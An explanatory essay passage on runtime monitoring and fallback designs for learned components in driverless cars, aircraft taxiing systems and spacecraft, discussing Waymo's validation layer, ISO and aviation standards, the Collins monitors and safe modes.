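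Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In an August post, Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard validation layer that monitors every trajectory its learned planner proposes before the car follows it. A trajectory is easier to check than a steering command because it gives the car's path for the next few seconds, so a monitor can calculate whether that path crosses a cyclist's. Whether a steering angle of three degrees is safe depends on what the software commands next.

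The post contrasts this design with an end-to-end network, which turns camera pixels directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says competitors' growing reliance on such networks introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since newer companies could catch up faster if more data and better models were enough.

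When the validation layer rejects a trajectory, the car must follow another plan or stop. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs continuously and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. This backup does not by itself protect against a bad trajectory from a working computer, and stopping still requires some knowledge of what is around the car.

The validation layer is itself AI-based, so its value depends on how many errors it shares with the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 miles. A validator that independently misses 1 per cent of these would let one through every 10 million miles. The detectors FCOS and SSD had 36 per cent of their errors in common. A validator that missed that share of the dangerous trajectories would let one through about every 280,000 miles.

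Shared training can cause such overlaps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that looks for weaknesses in its driving, all built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose network. If that model poorly represents a person lying on the road, the Simulator may generate few realistic examples and the Critic may not flag the Driver's mistake. Developing the parts together spreads improvements quickly, but it also makes testing by separate people with separate data more important.

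*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes clearer interfaces between learned and conventional parts. A perception network should output a label such as "pedestrian" together with its uncertainty, the time and place for which the result is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. If those conditions do not hold, it should output "unknown". With such an output, the Cruise taxi could have kept the pedestrian it lost track of in its model of the scene as a person at an unknown position, and a rule could have prohibited the car from moving until the software or a remote operator had found her. However, the proposal is a research agenda, and a network that is confidently wrong would still report a clear road.

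### What the car standards ask

Three international documents divide the problem according to the kind of fault.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Designers identify the hazards, set a fault-tolerant time interval, and provide mechanisms that detect a fault and bring the car to a safe state within that interval. The standard divides the time for handling a fault into detection and reaction, with no separate time for proving the cause. A designer may include a diagnostic test, but it has to fit within the same interval.

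ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Developers who follow it look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the resulting risk, and keep watching for new ones after release. Cruise's recall report describes one such condition, a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Engineers must find the cause to do this work, but they do so before release or after an incident, when no car's immediate response depends on the result.

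ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and builds on both standards. It covers malfunctions and insufficient performance of an AI component, as well as the data and training that produce its behaviour. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish sooner and with less agreement than a full standard.

A designer needs all three for a car like Cruise's. A mechanism that switches computers after a hardware fault might meet its ISO 26262 time limit and still not help when every computer has lost track of a pedestrian. The work on functional insufficiency must also cover the fallback, because pulling over uses learned perception too.

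### Aircraft: certifying the parts around the network

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, asks developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They cannot show this for a neural network in the usual way, which is to write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. In conventional software, if some code never runs, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have a function that nobody intended.

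In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) explains why this does not work for a learned component. Nothing in its source code can be traced to a requirement. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and testing a single image may run nearly all of it. We would learn almost nothing from full code coverage about what the network does with the next image, because the network's behaviour comes from its weights.

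Runtime assurance, the aviation form of the Simplex idea, lets certifiers examine parts of the system other than the network. Engineers can trace the monitor, the switch and the fallback to requirements and test them by established methods, even though the network may still behave unexpectedly.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes this arrangement. He and Schumann explain that the standard treats the learned component's output as unassured even when all its inputs are sound. The monitor is a conventional, separately certified program. The switch acts on the monitor's output without waiting for anyone to establish why the component is wrong.

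According to Cofer, the standard also aims to let a manufacturer improve the learned component without certifying the whole aircraft again, if the US regulator accepts the monitor and the architecture. This would suit networks, which developers retrain often. A worse network would cause more switches to the fallback but should not make the aircraft unsafe.

### The Collins taxiing system

Collins applied the design to an aircraft that steers along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images. The system must keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway, where it would block other aircraft.

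Three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centre line:

- the GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity;
- the vision monitor looks for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection;
- the inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations.

The system uses the GPS monitor by default, the vision monitor when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and the inertial monitor only when both are unavailable. This order reflects how position errors grow over time. A velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared also produces 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, but 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS estimate from time to time, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available.

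Depending on the result, the system commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain. It also shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from 5 metres per second. Slowing down first avoids some of the needless halts that an immediate switch would cause.

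A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It is meant to help the aircraft return to normal speed after a temporary intervention. Using a novelty score here is sensible because the conventional monitors still protect the aircraft if the score is wrong.

Collins tested the arrangement with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations on chosen cases do not show how often the system would miss a danger or stop unnecessarily.

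Cofer also raises the main difficulty, which is whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because position relative to a line is a simple quantity that several instruments measure. Like the network, the vision monitor depends on camera images, but GPS does not. For detecting people, however, no comparable instrument measures whether a network has overlooked someone.

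He and Schumann extend the standard arrangement by adding a second network. If the active network performs badly, the monitor first checks whether another network suits the current light and image quality, and it switches to the conventional fallback only if none does. This preserves performance, but choosing the network relies on tests that showed where each one works well. Outside the tested conditions, going straight to the fallback is safer.

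### The state of the aviation rules

The European regulator EASA published its first usable guidance for machine learning in 2021, covering systems that assist a human. He and Schumann group its main objectives under five headings: the concept of operations, safety assessment, data, the learning process, and the reduction of remaining safety risk. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with a human. These concept papers describe what EASA expects of applicants but are not binding rules.

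SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are still developing a joint process standard for airborne AI, according to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product. The paper argues that guidance for aviation, nuclear power and national security has converged on a common pattern: a validated reference that makes the decision, an independent check on every important action, explicit treatment of unfamiliar inputs, a human who can override the system, and a documented lifecycle.

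Their summary states that the guidance "now requires this pattern", which is too strong. The paper itself acknowledges that its sources, which include a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a presidential memorandum, concept papers, an unfinished standard and research articles, do not form a single certification regime. GURU is also built on the pattern, so the company benefits if customers believe the pattern is mandatory. The sources do support the weaker claim that regulators and researchers expect some protection outside the learned component.

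### Spacecraft: safe mode first, diagnosis later

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, switches off equipment it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, and keeps its radio on to receive instructions. In 2021, Hubble's instruments stayed in a similar state for a month while engineers looked for a fault.

A spacecraft at Mars has to respond to a fault on its own at first. Its radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers learn of the fault too late to stop its first effects. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, gives communication delay as one reason spacecraft need to make more decisions on board.

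Safe mode suits spacecraft because they can often wait while coasting. If a satellite uses 50 watts and its battery has 100 watt-hours to spare, it has two hours to point its panels at the Sun, 36,000 times as long as the 200 milliseconds in the steering example. Once it has power and a radio link, engineers can investigate for weeks. A spacecraft that is firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet cannot wait, because an interruption could make it miss the planet. Designers must therefore let a backup continue the firing, much as Orion's remaining computers keep working when one goes silent.

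Safe mode also has to run on whatever still works after a fault. NASA reports that engineers have often added fault management only after designing the normal system, as a "bandage fix". For HelioSwarm, a planned mission with one hub and eight smaller satellites, a NASA-funded company used software to list possible faults and their effects from the early design and to recommend where to place sensors. At that stage, engineers can add a sensor that tells two faults apart by changing a drawing, but they can't add one after launch.

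Learned controllers have steered real spacecraft, but so far only in short tests. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to move Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. On 30 October 2025 a University of Würzburg team used a neural network, trained entirely in simulation, to turn the small satellite InnoCube to a commanded orientation. The team compared the network with InnoCube's conventional controller, which is the obvious backup.

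Such a backup can start at once, but it takes over the satellite in whatever condition the network left it. InnoCube turns by speeding up or slowing down small internal flywheels (reaction wheels). If a bad controller drives a wheel to its maximum speed, the backup cannot use that wheel to turn the satellite further in one direction. On many small satellites, the backup must first slow the wheel using coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, which can take hours. A monitor for a learned attitude controller should therefore limit the wheel speeds as well as the satellite's rotation, and switch to the backup while it can still point the panels at the Sun.
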